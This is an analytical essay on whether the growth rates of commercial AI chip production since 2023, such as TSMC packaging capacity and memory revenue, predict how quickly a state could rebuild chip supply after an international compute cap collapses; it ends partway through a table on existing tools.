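# Whether commercial AI chip ramp rates predict state-directed expansion after a compute cap

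## Defining the cap, its collapse and the comparison

A compute cap is an international limit on the computing power available for artificial intelligence. Governments could cap the size of training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), the number of chips anyone may hold, or the number factories may make. No such cap exists as of October 2026, but several groups have drafted one. Every draft raises the question of how quickly a state that walked away could build up its supply of AI chips if the deal failed.

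An expansion's ramp rate is its speed, expressed as a yearly growth factor or a doubling time. The current commercial expansion in AI chip production began in 2023, when companies wanted far more chips than manufacturers had planned to make. Its ramp rate, the commercial baseline, can serve as a starting estimate of how fast a state could expand production after a cap collapses. The state could move faster than this if it saw the collapse coming, since it might have tools in storage, public money to spend and legal power over its firms. It could also move more slowly, because it might have lost the engineers who knew how to run the production lines and the foreign companies that used to sell it equipment. No published study appears to test the comparison directly. Because there is no record of a compute cap, let alone of one collapsing, any figure for the state-directed case is an inference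 from expansions that took place under other conditions.

### From wafer to data centre

Production starts in a fab, a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers. A wafer for an advanced processor spends months there while machines deposit thin layers, pattern them with light and etch away the surplus, hundreds of times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into individual pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work.

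A processor die can process data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Nearly all leading AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and are made in separate fabs. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory in one unit. The best-known version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. After testing, assemblers mount the packaged chips in servers, and the owner installs the servers in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

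AI chip production depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe these chokepoints in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and no rival matches the scale or yield of its packaging. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from fab to data centre and that, in the worst case, governments could halt production. The same concentration would hamper a state that wanted to expand on its own, since it would have few other suppliers for a missing part.

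Because each finished chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, the slowest step limits output. Suppose a country can make enough processor dies for 100,000 AI chips a month, enough memory for 70,000 and enough packaging for 50,000. It can finish only 50,000 chips a month, and doubling its fabs would not change that. If it doubled its packaging lines instead, output would rise to 70,000, a gain of 40 per cent from a 100 per cent expansion, because memory would become the new limit. The growth rate of one step is therefore a poor estimate of the growth rate of finished chips, unless that step is the slowest throughout.

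### Breakout time

Breakout time is the usual measure of how well an arms agreement holds. It is the time a state needs to reach the capability the agreement withheld, starting from its decision to break or leave the agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the capability is normally enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 agreement between Iran and a group of world powers aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a weapon, so that other governments would have time to notice an attempt to build one and respond.

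A proposal that circulated in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would define an AI pause in the same way. Overseers would choose the permitted AI models and chip holdings so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal defines these as AI that improves itself without human help and AI that enables attacks with biological weapons. The two to three years include a safety margin because the author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year. The author concedes that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

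This scheme trades off chips against model strength. A pause that permits a stronger model and a certain number of chips per holder might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers would lower the permitted level to compensate.

The proposal acknowledges that uranium is an imperfect guide. Each advance in AI helps researchers make the next one, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment. A ceiling on chip holdings also provides a breakout time of two or three years only if a state that leaves the agreement stays near the ceiling for that long. If the state could multiply its stock in eighteen months, the breakout time would be shorter than planned, so the overseers would need to estimate the ramp rate before setting the ceiling. Chip supply is only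 one component of breakout, because the state also has to find power for the chips and train a model on them.

### What the cap leaves standing

Caps differ in how much AI chip production capacity a state has when they fail. Under a use cap, governments limit what people may do with AI chips but factories keep making them, so a state that leaves the cap has running lines, experienced crews and current suppliers. A production cap limits AI chip output to a quota, so some lines are idle or have switched to other products, and the state has to bring them back. In a shutdown, owners close or dismantle the AI chip lines, so the state has to start by rebuilding them.

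The most detailed treaty text is close to a use cap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a run) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Factories would keep producing chips, and inspectors would track new ones into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025.

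If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and training software achieves 40 per cent of that, sixteen H100s would need around five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. A thousand would need a month. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A large state that left the agreement could therefore break the training limit without making any new chips, by taking control of the monitored facilities on its own soil. New production would matter in the longer contest afterwards, in which each side's total stock of chips counts.

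The agreement is a use cap with exceptions. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits on chip production among its measures and cite it for the rule that production stops at any fab inspectors cannot track. A country could therefore have production lines running in the fabs inspectors can track and shut down in the others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

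The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario, Plan A, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation and states that it is not its best guess about the future. Chip factories keep working under the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they comply. According to Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments also auction permits to limit how fast new computing power comes into use.

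Even with that restraint, the world's stock of computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, quotes the project's own figures, in which the stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. A state that broke the deal would start from its own share of that stock, which Forethought puts at 35 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for China in 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes a runaway cycle of AI-led AI research about five times faster.

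Plan A relies on a safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips there would stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement in reverse. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and stop sending the messages. The target is the computing power that countries added after the deal, according to an interview summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Forethought adds that each country keeps a reserve in cold storage, equal to its holdings before the deal, which would be spared. Fabs and robots would also have to be in special zones where the rival could easily destroy them.

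Forethought doubts that a government would go through with destroying a rival's data centres. As in nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation would hold each side back: China would leave American data centres alone, knowing it would lose its own in return. Destroying fabs and robots as well would wreck most of the physical economy. This objection is stronger for a government that has begun to waver than for one that still believes a fast race would end in disaster for everybody, an exception Forethought acknowledges.

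A failed Plan A could leave the state with very different starting points. If nobody carries out the threat, the state keeps both its chips and its working production lines. If rivals destroy everything within reach, it has its cold storage but no modern fabs, much as it would after a shutdown. In the awkward case, rivals destroy the data centres but the fabs survive. When a stock grows fivefold a year, four-fifths of it was made in the last twelve months, so fabs that merely repeated that output would replace the whole stock in about fifteen months. At a growth factor of 1.6, typical of the later years, replacement would take a little under three years. The calculation leaves out chips that wear out, and including them would imply higher output and a quicker recovery. These estimates support Forethought's remark that destroying data centres achieves little if the fabs remain.

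*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, reports that Plan A's authors see a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would fail or become seriously impaired within ten years. It also reports that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening in the first place.

Some of the plan's critics would restrict the hardware itself. In an online discussion after the AI Futures Project announcement, one contributor to the scenario argued for "Plan A*", which lets research on algorithms continue and slows progress by heavily restricting chip supply. The contributor guessed that in many circumstances this alone would buy 15 to 30 years. Forethought leans towards a ban on building new fabs and adding computing power, at least to begin with. Its main argument is that a ban keeps options open, because governments could release hardware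 later but would find it very hard to destroy once they had let it grow. Forethought concedes that bringing more computing power online "will take a while". That delay depends on the ramp rate after a production cap, and a longer delay weakens the argument.

Other readers of Plan A asked why the two governments should not destroy the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment that builds EUV machines, and disperse the teams so that their knowledge fades. The attraction is a much longer breakout time, conceivably a decade or more. That figure can only be a judgement, since no country has ever dismantled a leading-edge chip industry and then tried to rebuild it.

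### Fixing the starting conditions

A forecaster can't estimate how fast a state could expand without first specifying the case. Five conditions largely define it.

- Which state is expanding, and with whom? A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have every step of the chain described above. The United States alone would have the EUV machines already installed in its fabs but no manufacturer of new ones, and it would lack most of TSMC's capacity. China has its own chip designers and fabs but would have to replace the foreign suppliers at most of the chokepoints.
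- How much warning did it have? Breakout time runs from the decision to leave, which may come long before the announcement. A government that decides two years ahead can order tools and hire staff while it still appears to comply. A government that its rival's departure takes by surprise has to place its orders on the first day.
- How long did the cap last? Plan A runs for eleven years, and Scher and colleagues contemplate decades. After one year most of the old workforce is still around and the tools are current. After fifteen, many engineers have retired or changed trade.
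- Did the agreement allow preparation, or did the state prepare in secret? Plan A's cold storage is an open reserve that both sides know about. Secret preparation has to stay small. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex, so a cheating state would more plausibly hoard parts and tools than run a hidden factory.
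- Is the target a monthly output or a total number of chips? A state that wants to match a rival's industry cares about the monthly figure. A state that wants to train one very large model needs a certain number of chips in hand, and what it already owns counts towards the total.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because a growth rate alone doesn't determine totals. For example, two states could both double their chip output every year, in yearly steps, even if one restarts at 100,000 chips a month and the other at 10,000.

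| Year after the cap fails | High start: chips a month | High start: total so far | Low start: chips a month | Low start: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 3.6 million | 20,000 | 360,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 8.4 million | 40,000 | 840,000 |

A state that starts at *q* chips a month makes a total of 12 × *q* × (2^*n* − 1) chips in *n* years. Both states ramp at the same rate throughout, but after the cap fails, the one with the low start takes a little over six years to reach 8.4 million chips, while the other takes three.

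Starting output can distort the growth rate too. A state that reopens idle lines after a production cap might raise output tenfold within months, then slow abruptly once every existing line is busy, so a rate taken from those first months would badly overstate later growth. After a shutdown, starting output is zero, and multiplying it by any growth factor still gives zero. Before applying any ramp rate, the forecaster has to estimate when the first working chips will be produced and how many there will be.

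## Measuring the commercial expansion since 2023

The commercial expansion built on capacity, suppliers and customers that TSMC already had. At the end of 2023, it could package about 14,500 wafers a month. Packaging, memory, finished chips and total computing power have all grown quickly since then, but at different rates, so the baseline depends on which one a forecaster measures.

Packaging was the slowest step in AI chip production for much of the period. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it a binding constraint on production in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the worst of the shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output.

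### TSMC's packaging capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so analysts rely on trade estimates. Epoch AI uses a series drawn largely from a list in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, posted on the industry site SemiWiki at the end of 2024. The table adds the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027. Growth up to 2025 is measured between midpoints.

| Year-end | Wafers per month | Growth over the previous year | Status |
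|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Trade estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | Trade estimate |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | Forecast from 2024 that analysts now use as an estimate |
| 2026 | 106,000 to over 130,000 | 1.5–1.9 times | Conflicting forecasts from autumn 2026 |
| 2027 | 180,000–227,000 | 1.3–2.1 times | Conflicting forecasts from autumn 2026 |

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the midpoint rose from 14,500 to 70,000, a factor of 4.83. The yearly growth factor is the square root of that, about 2.2. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 divided by ln *g*, where *g* is the yearly factor, which gives a little under 11 months.

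The ranges in the table allow for growth of between 2.0 and 2.4 times a year. At the slow end, from 16,000 to 65,000, capacity would double about every 12 months, and at the fast end, from 13,000 to 75,000, every nine and a half months. TSMC's own guidance fits the slow end. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024) reports that the company told investors capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) reports that a TSMC vice-president also spoke of growth above 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2026. That lower figure was only a floor, and capacity seems to have grown at least sevenfold in the last three of those four years.

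The 2025 figure is a forecast that Nenni made before the year began, but it is fairly consistent with other evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates from chip sales that the four designers used about 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, or roughly 560,000 wafers. If TSMC began the year at 37,500 wafers a month and expanded steadily, it would have needed to reach at least 56,000 a month by December to package that many. Even this lower figure implies that capacity has almost doubled each year on average since 2023. The check is indirect because Epoch AI has to assume how many packages fit on each wafer.

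Other forecasts from late 2024 would have given a different baseline. In October, TrendForce reported a forecast of 80,000 wafers a month for 2025 and as many as 150,000 for 2026. Two months later, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of 70,000 for 2025 and 90,000 for 2026. Treating the October forecast for 2025 as fact would give growth of 2.35 times a year.

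The newest forecasts disagree just as much, although most of them date from the same few weeks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* quotes industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites Taiwan's *China Times* for figures of over 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. Chen (2026) had already reported market talk of the 200,000 figure in July, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. TecnoAndroid, drawing on other Taiwanese reports, also gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 but forecasts that TSMC will reach 260,000 only at the end of 2028.

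The bank UBS has a still lower forecast of 180,000 for TSMC at the end of 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*. UBS also forecasts 270,000 for the whole world, including the packaging companies ASE and Amkor. Using that worldwide total for TSMC alone would overstate TSMC's capacity by half.

Some of the conflict may come from definitions. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 142,000 during 2026, it would average 106,000, so the two figures for that year could describe the same expansion. The disagreement about 2027 is harder to explain. The figures in Tom's Hardware imply that capacity will grow by a factor of 2.1 during that year, those from the *China Times* by 1.5, and TecnoAndroid's by about 1.4 a year until the end of 2028. UBS's numbers leave at most 140,000 for TSMC at the end of 2026, so its forecast implies growth by a factor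 of roughly 1.3 or a little more. Until actual capacity figures are available for these years, the two years from 2023 to 2025 are a safer baseline than any longer period.

### From capacity to computing power

The number of wafers TSMC packages in a year depends on its capacity in every month, not just at year-end. If capacity climbed in a straight line between the midpoints, TSMC could have packaged about 312,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025. That is growth of 2.1 times, compared with 1.9 times for year-end capacity. Mixing the two measures causes larger errors. Average monthly capacity in 2024 was 26,000 wafers, and capacity in the last month of 2025 was 70,000. These figures are eighteen months apart, so treating the 2.7-fold increase between them as one year's growth would overstate the yearly rate, which is 1.9 times.

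It is easy to make the same mistake with the forecasts for 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, an average of about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. UBS's forecast of 180,000 is for monthly capacity at the end of the year. If TSMC started 2027 with capacity for 130,000 wafers a month and expanded steadily, it would need to reach about 230,000 by December to average 180,000 over the year.

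Chip sales also lag behind production. Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes the processor wafer about ten weeks before a chip is sold and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. At a growth rate of 2.2 times a year, capacity rises by 13 per cent in eight weeks, so comparing a quarter's sales with the same quarter's capacity understates how heavily the packaging lines were used.

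High-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew at a similar pace to packaging, but the best evidence is revenue, which is a rough guide to quantity because prices vary between generations of HBM. Epoch AI puts the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.9. The quarterly market rose from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025, or 2.4 times a year. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 it grew only 1.5 times, partly because Chinese companies had inflated the earlier quarter by stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. CNAS reports that total HBM bandwidth, the rate at which all the memory combined can move data, has increased by over four times a year. Much of that increase presumably came from faster memory.

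Growth in the number of finished chips differs between designers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's quarterly output of Trainium2 chips rose from 210,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth, a rate of just under 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Annualising that increase would be misleading, because four such quarters in a row would multiply output more than sevenfold, and much faster growth in one product can simply mean that its designer has secured capacity that would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

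Total computing power has grown faster than any of these physical measures except bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into "H100 equivalents" by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations a second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and a chip's real performance may differ from its specification. By this measure, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during a surge led by the H100. In May 2026, CNAS put the growth rate at over threefold a year.

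| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 2.2 times | 10.6 months |
| HBM market, in dollars | 2024 to 2025 | 1.9 times | 12.5 months |
| Trainium2 chips | First to last quarter of 2025 | 1.9 times | 13.4 months |
| Computing power of chips sold | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9.1 months |

Even the growth in computing power partly continues an earlier trend. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019. That figure measures growth in the whole stock, while the 2.5 measures growth in quarterly additions, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, attributing all of the recent growth to the surge in demand after 2023 would ignore the earlier trend.

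### Why the rates differ

The link between packaging and computing power is a product of four factors:

growth in computing power = growth in wafers packaged × growth in packages per wafer × growth in packaging yield × growth in computing power per chip

Suppose a manufacturer packages 2.2 times as many wafers as the year before. Each wafer holds 30 per cent fewer packages because the packages are larger, yield improves by 2 per cent, and each chip is 1.6 times as powerful. The manufacturer then produces 1.57 times as many chips, with 2.5 times the total computing power. These inputs are invented, but they show how both figures can be right for the same factory.

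Packages have become larger because designers put more into each one. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large processor dies to eight stacks of memory. TSMC's chief executive said in October 2026 that the company was making packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that TSMC plans to reach nine times the reticle size and eventually fourteen. Moving from five to nine would cut the number of packages per wafer by about 44 per cent, so TSMC would need 80 per cent more wafer capacity to produce the same number of packages.

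Yields have a smaller effect and soon reach a limit. Epoch AI models yields of 95 to 99 per cent for the older form of CoWoS. Yields for the newer form, which TSMC introduced for Blackwell, started lower, and a design change fixed the worst of the problem by late 2024. Raising yields from, say, 80 to 96 per cent increases output by a fifth without new machines, but a factory can make that gain only once.

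Memory per chip has also risen, from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 288 in Nvidia's B300, so memory makers could produce 3.6 times as many gigabytes without supplying enough for any more chips. Tom's Hardware also reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could take as much as seven times as long. A factory that doubles its packaging lines without adding testers may not ship many more chips.

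Better chips are the part of the expansion that writers most easily mistake for factory growth. In the quarter when TPU shipments rose by 65 per cent, the total computing power shipped doubled, because Google was also moving to a more powerful model. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with chip efficiency contributing a factor of 1.35 and chip production 1.65.

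If efficiency did improve by 1.35 times a year, production would have to grow by about 1.85 times a year to match Epoch AI's overall growth rate of 2.5. This split is uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimates of wafer use imply that the four designers used about 2.2 times as many processor wafers in 2025 as in 2024, which would mean a smaller improvement in efficiency. Under either split, a state that restarts an old chip design gets only the growth from production. It gets the efficiency gains as well only if its designers have kept working during the cap or it can obtain someone else's designs.

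### What the surge drew on

The commercial expansion looks fast partly because it needed very few new fabs for processors. Epoch AI estimates that the world's factories produced about 2.5 million advanced logic wafers (for processors at the 3- and 5-nanometre generations) in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The four AI designers used about 180,000 of these wafers, or 7 per cent, in 2024 and about 380,000, or 10 per cent, in 2025. Other Epoch AI estimates put their share as high as 11 or 12 per cent, which is still a small share. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the rest.

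AI companies could therefore double their supply of processor wafers by obtaining another 200,000 from an industry that made millions. They could get some of these by outbidding other customers. According to Epoch AI's figures, production for everybody else grew by more than a million wafers, so AI's gain didn't require an overall cut in production of other chips. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at around 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100 per cent by the end of the year.

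Fabs that companies ordered in response to the surge could not have contributed much. CNAS estimates that a fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so one that TSMC began in mid-2023 would have opened in mid-2025 at the earliest. TSMC and the main memory makers also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

Packaging did need new capacity, but TSMC already had a new packaging plant in Zhunan and was placing rush orders for equipment to fill it in 2023, SemiAnalysis reported at the time. It later bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux. TrendForce put the time to build a packaging plant at one and a half to two years, down from three to five, so most of the growth before the end of 2024 must have come from fitting machines into buildings that already existed or were well under construction. A state without such buildings couldn't expect to match the 2.6-fold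 growth of that first year.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. According to CNAS, AI companies at first got more HBM by buying a larger share of existing DRAM production. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

The American designers also gained from China's loss. In the last quarter of 2024 they used about 64 per cent of a $7.5 billion HBM market, and a year later 97 per cent of an $11.2 billion one. Their consumption grew 2.2 times while the market grew only 1.5 times, and the difference came from their larger share. By then memory had replaced packaging as the tightest step. The four designers' share of CoWoS capacity had fallen from 99 per cent at the start of 2025 to 84 per cent at the end. The CoWoS growth rate for late 2025 therefore probably overstates how fast the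 whole chain could expand.

Much of the reserve had gone by 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of packaging and of its two most advanced kinds of wafer. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter and smartphones 21 per cent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. The shortage will ease mainly through new construction. Reporting on TSMC's October results in *台积电法说会*, 张 writes that the company's second Arizona fab should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028.

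### Which caps would leave a reserve

How long AI chip production can keep growing at the commercial rate depends on the reserve of advanced wafers it can draw on. If AI chips use 10 per cent of a fixed wafer supply and that use grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, they will use 22 per cent after one year, 48 per cent after two and the whole supply just before the end of the third. If they already use half, they will reach the limit in under eleven months. After that, growth depends on how quickly new fabs can be built.

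A production cap could recreate the conditions of 2023, or ones more favorable to rapid expansion. If governments hold AI chips to a quota while fabs go on making processors for phones and computers, a state that leaves the agreement can switch those fabs back to AI chips. The reserve of fab capacity might be larger than in 2023, because TSMC has since added leading-edge capacity for AI customers, which a cap would shift to other products. But Epoch AI describes packaging and HBM as almost exclusively AI products, so a quota would leave many of those lines idle, and they would probably limit production again after a restart. Once the idle lines are running, the packaging baseline, growth of 2.2 times a year, fits this case best.

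Under a use cap, AI companies might well keep buying as large a share of wafers as they do now. Few other wafers could then be diverted to AI chips, and the right comparison would be TSMC's growth from 2026 onwards, when it has to build fabs as well as packaging plants. More wafers could be diverted if restrictions on AI use had already reduced demand for the chips and pushed fabs towards other products.

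How much reserve chipmaking capacity remains after a shutdown depends on what the agreement counted as an AI production line. If owners dismantled only the packaging and HBM lines, the processor fabs would survive. If they closed every fab capable of making an advanced AI processor, they would also close the phone industry's most advanced suppliers, and no reserve would remain. A state also needs access to the reserve to use it. Most of this capacity is in Taiwan, so a production cap could leave plenty of spare wafer capacity worldwide but very little in the country that broke the agreement.

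### Extending the baseline

Rapid growth from a small base rarely continues at the same rate. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The factor fell because the base was larger, even though TSMC added more capacity in 2025 (32,500 wafers a month) than in 2024 (23,000). If capacity grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from the end of 2025, it would reach 154,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 338,000 at the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is about 50 per cent above the highest current forecast for TSMC and nearly 90 per cent above the lowest.

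The slowdown is less clear in computing power. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and a lull between generations of Nvidia chips could explain them.

The monthly wafer capacity added each year is useful alongside the growth factor for predicting a state-directed expansion. A state that restarts with 5,000 packaged wafers a month would reach only 11,000 after a year at the baseline rate, an increase of 6,000, whereas TSMC added 23,000 in 2024. The baseline may therefore be too slow at first for a state that can get the machines and the people. A state that starts with 100,000 would have to add 120,000 in a year to match the baseline. That is nearly four times what TSMC added in 2025, and TSMC would add that much in 2027 only under the most ambitious forecast.

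## Adjusting for tools already installed or in storage

TSMC had to buy, install and tune most of the machines behind its growth in packaging after 2023. A state that leaves a compute cap might already have the machines it needs, installed or in storage. Owning them would speed up its expansion only if getting them would otherwise have caused the delay.

### From decision to output

A new production line starts with a building and its cleanroom, the filtered space where the tools operate. The owner also orders the tools and waits for them to arrive, a delay called the tool lead time. Engineers install the tools, then qualify them by testing and adjusting them until they produce reliably. Output and yield then climb towards the planned level. Ordering can overlap with building, so adding up the durations would overstate the total time.

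*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports an average of 682 days between the start of construction and the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. In the last decade of that period, the average was 642 days in Taiwan, 675 in China and 918 in the United States. These figures leave out permits and planning, and they include fabs much simpler than today's most advanced ones.

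Exyte, which builds fabs, has more recent figures. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months in Taiwan from permitting and design to handover. An Exyte executive told an industry conference that it takes 38 months to reach the start of wafer production in the United States and 34 in Europe, according to Semiconductor Digest. He attributed much of Taiwan's speed to experience. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, is less optimistic, putting construction at two to three years and the ramp-up at another one to two, SemiWiki reports.

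Installation is slow because a fab has so many tools. Hamling writes in *Tooling up the CHIPS Act* that most tools arrive in tens of crates and take a specialist team from the manufacturer several weeks to install. A large fab may have 2,000 tools. If each took four weeks and there were enough specialists to install 200 at a time, installation would take 40 weeks.

Packaging plants are quicker. *Delving into TSMC's planned CoWoS packaging plants in Chiayi* (Focus Taiwan, 2024) reported that TSMC planned to start building its first plant in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, in May 2024 and to begin mass production in 2028. Archaeological remains delayed one of the buildings, and TrendForce (2025) reported that tool deliveries had slipped by a quarter after two accidents. Even so, Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reported in July 2026 that the first plant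 was in mass production, about 26 months after the planned start of construction. Engineers had only recently begun installing and testing its equipment in early December 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025), so installation and testing took around eight months at most.

An existing building saves more time. TrendForce reports that TSMC wanted the Innolux factory in Tainan mainly to avoid a lengthy environmental assessment. TrendForce (2025) expected the first tools to arrive there in April 2025 and mass production to start as early as the second half of that year.

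| Step | Packaging line | Fab for advanced processors |
|---|---|---|
| Building and cleanroom | About 18 months | About 19 months in Taiwan, longer elsewhere |
| Tool lead time | Up to 8 months | Up to 8 months for most tools, more than a year for EUV machines |
| Installation and qualification | 3–8 months | 6–12 months (assumed) |
| Rise to full output | 3–6 months (assumed) | 12–24 months |

The assumed figure for fab installation allows for the 40 weeks calculated above. The packaging figure is a guess that output rises faster because packaging has fewer steps. With these numbers, a new fab in Taiwan would start production after 25 to 31 months, which is consistent with Wei's estimate.

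### Waiting for tools

Chipmaking equipment that used to arrive three to six months after it was ordered can now take as long as eight, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. One reason is that TSMC underestimated how much it would need. By July, its estimate for the year was 1.9 times the original. It reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts because getting the tools on time mattered more.

The eight-month wait for tools in 2026 is a figure from a boom. After a production cap, toolmakers might have few other orders and deliver faster, but if the shutdown was long, they might have closed their own assembly lines, and the wait could be years. A forecaster who uses the 2026 figure is assuming that the toolmakers stayed in business throughout the cap.

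The queue is longest for ASML's EUV machines. The company shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) expects to make about 65 in 2026 and 30 per cent more, or about 85, in 2027. It is studying another 30 per cent increase for 2028, which would bring output to about 110. In July 2026, the company already had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. By October, it expected demand to exceed planned output in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

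A new customer ordering in late 2026 would therefore probably wait until 2028 for a machine. Twenty machines in storage would equal almost a third of ASML's 2026 output, so even a small reserve could matter a great deal to a state that ASML won't supply or can't supply soon.

Chipmakers can also increase output from the machines they already have. ASML sells upgrades that raise productivity, and many are mainly software, so they need little downtime (ASML, 2026). A machine kept in storage throughout the cap would not have received these upgrades.

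### Which steps disappear

Existing tools could be in one of four situations when a cap fails.

| Tools when the cap fails | Building | Order and delivery | Installation | Qualification | Rise to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running on other chips | None | None | Little or none | Shorter | Shorter |
| Installed but idle | None | None | None | Repeated | Probably shorter |
| In crates, with a cleanroom ready | None | None | Full | Full | Full |
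| In crates, with no cleanroom | Full | None | Full | Full | Full |

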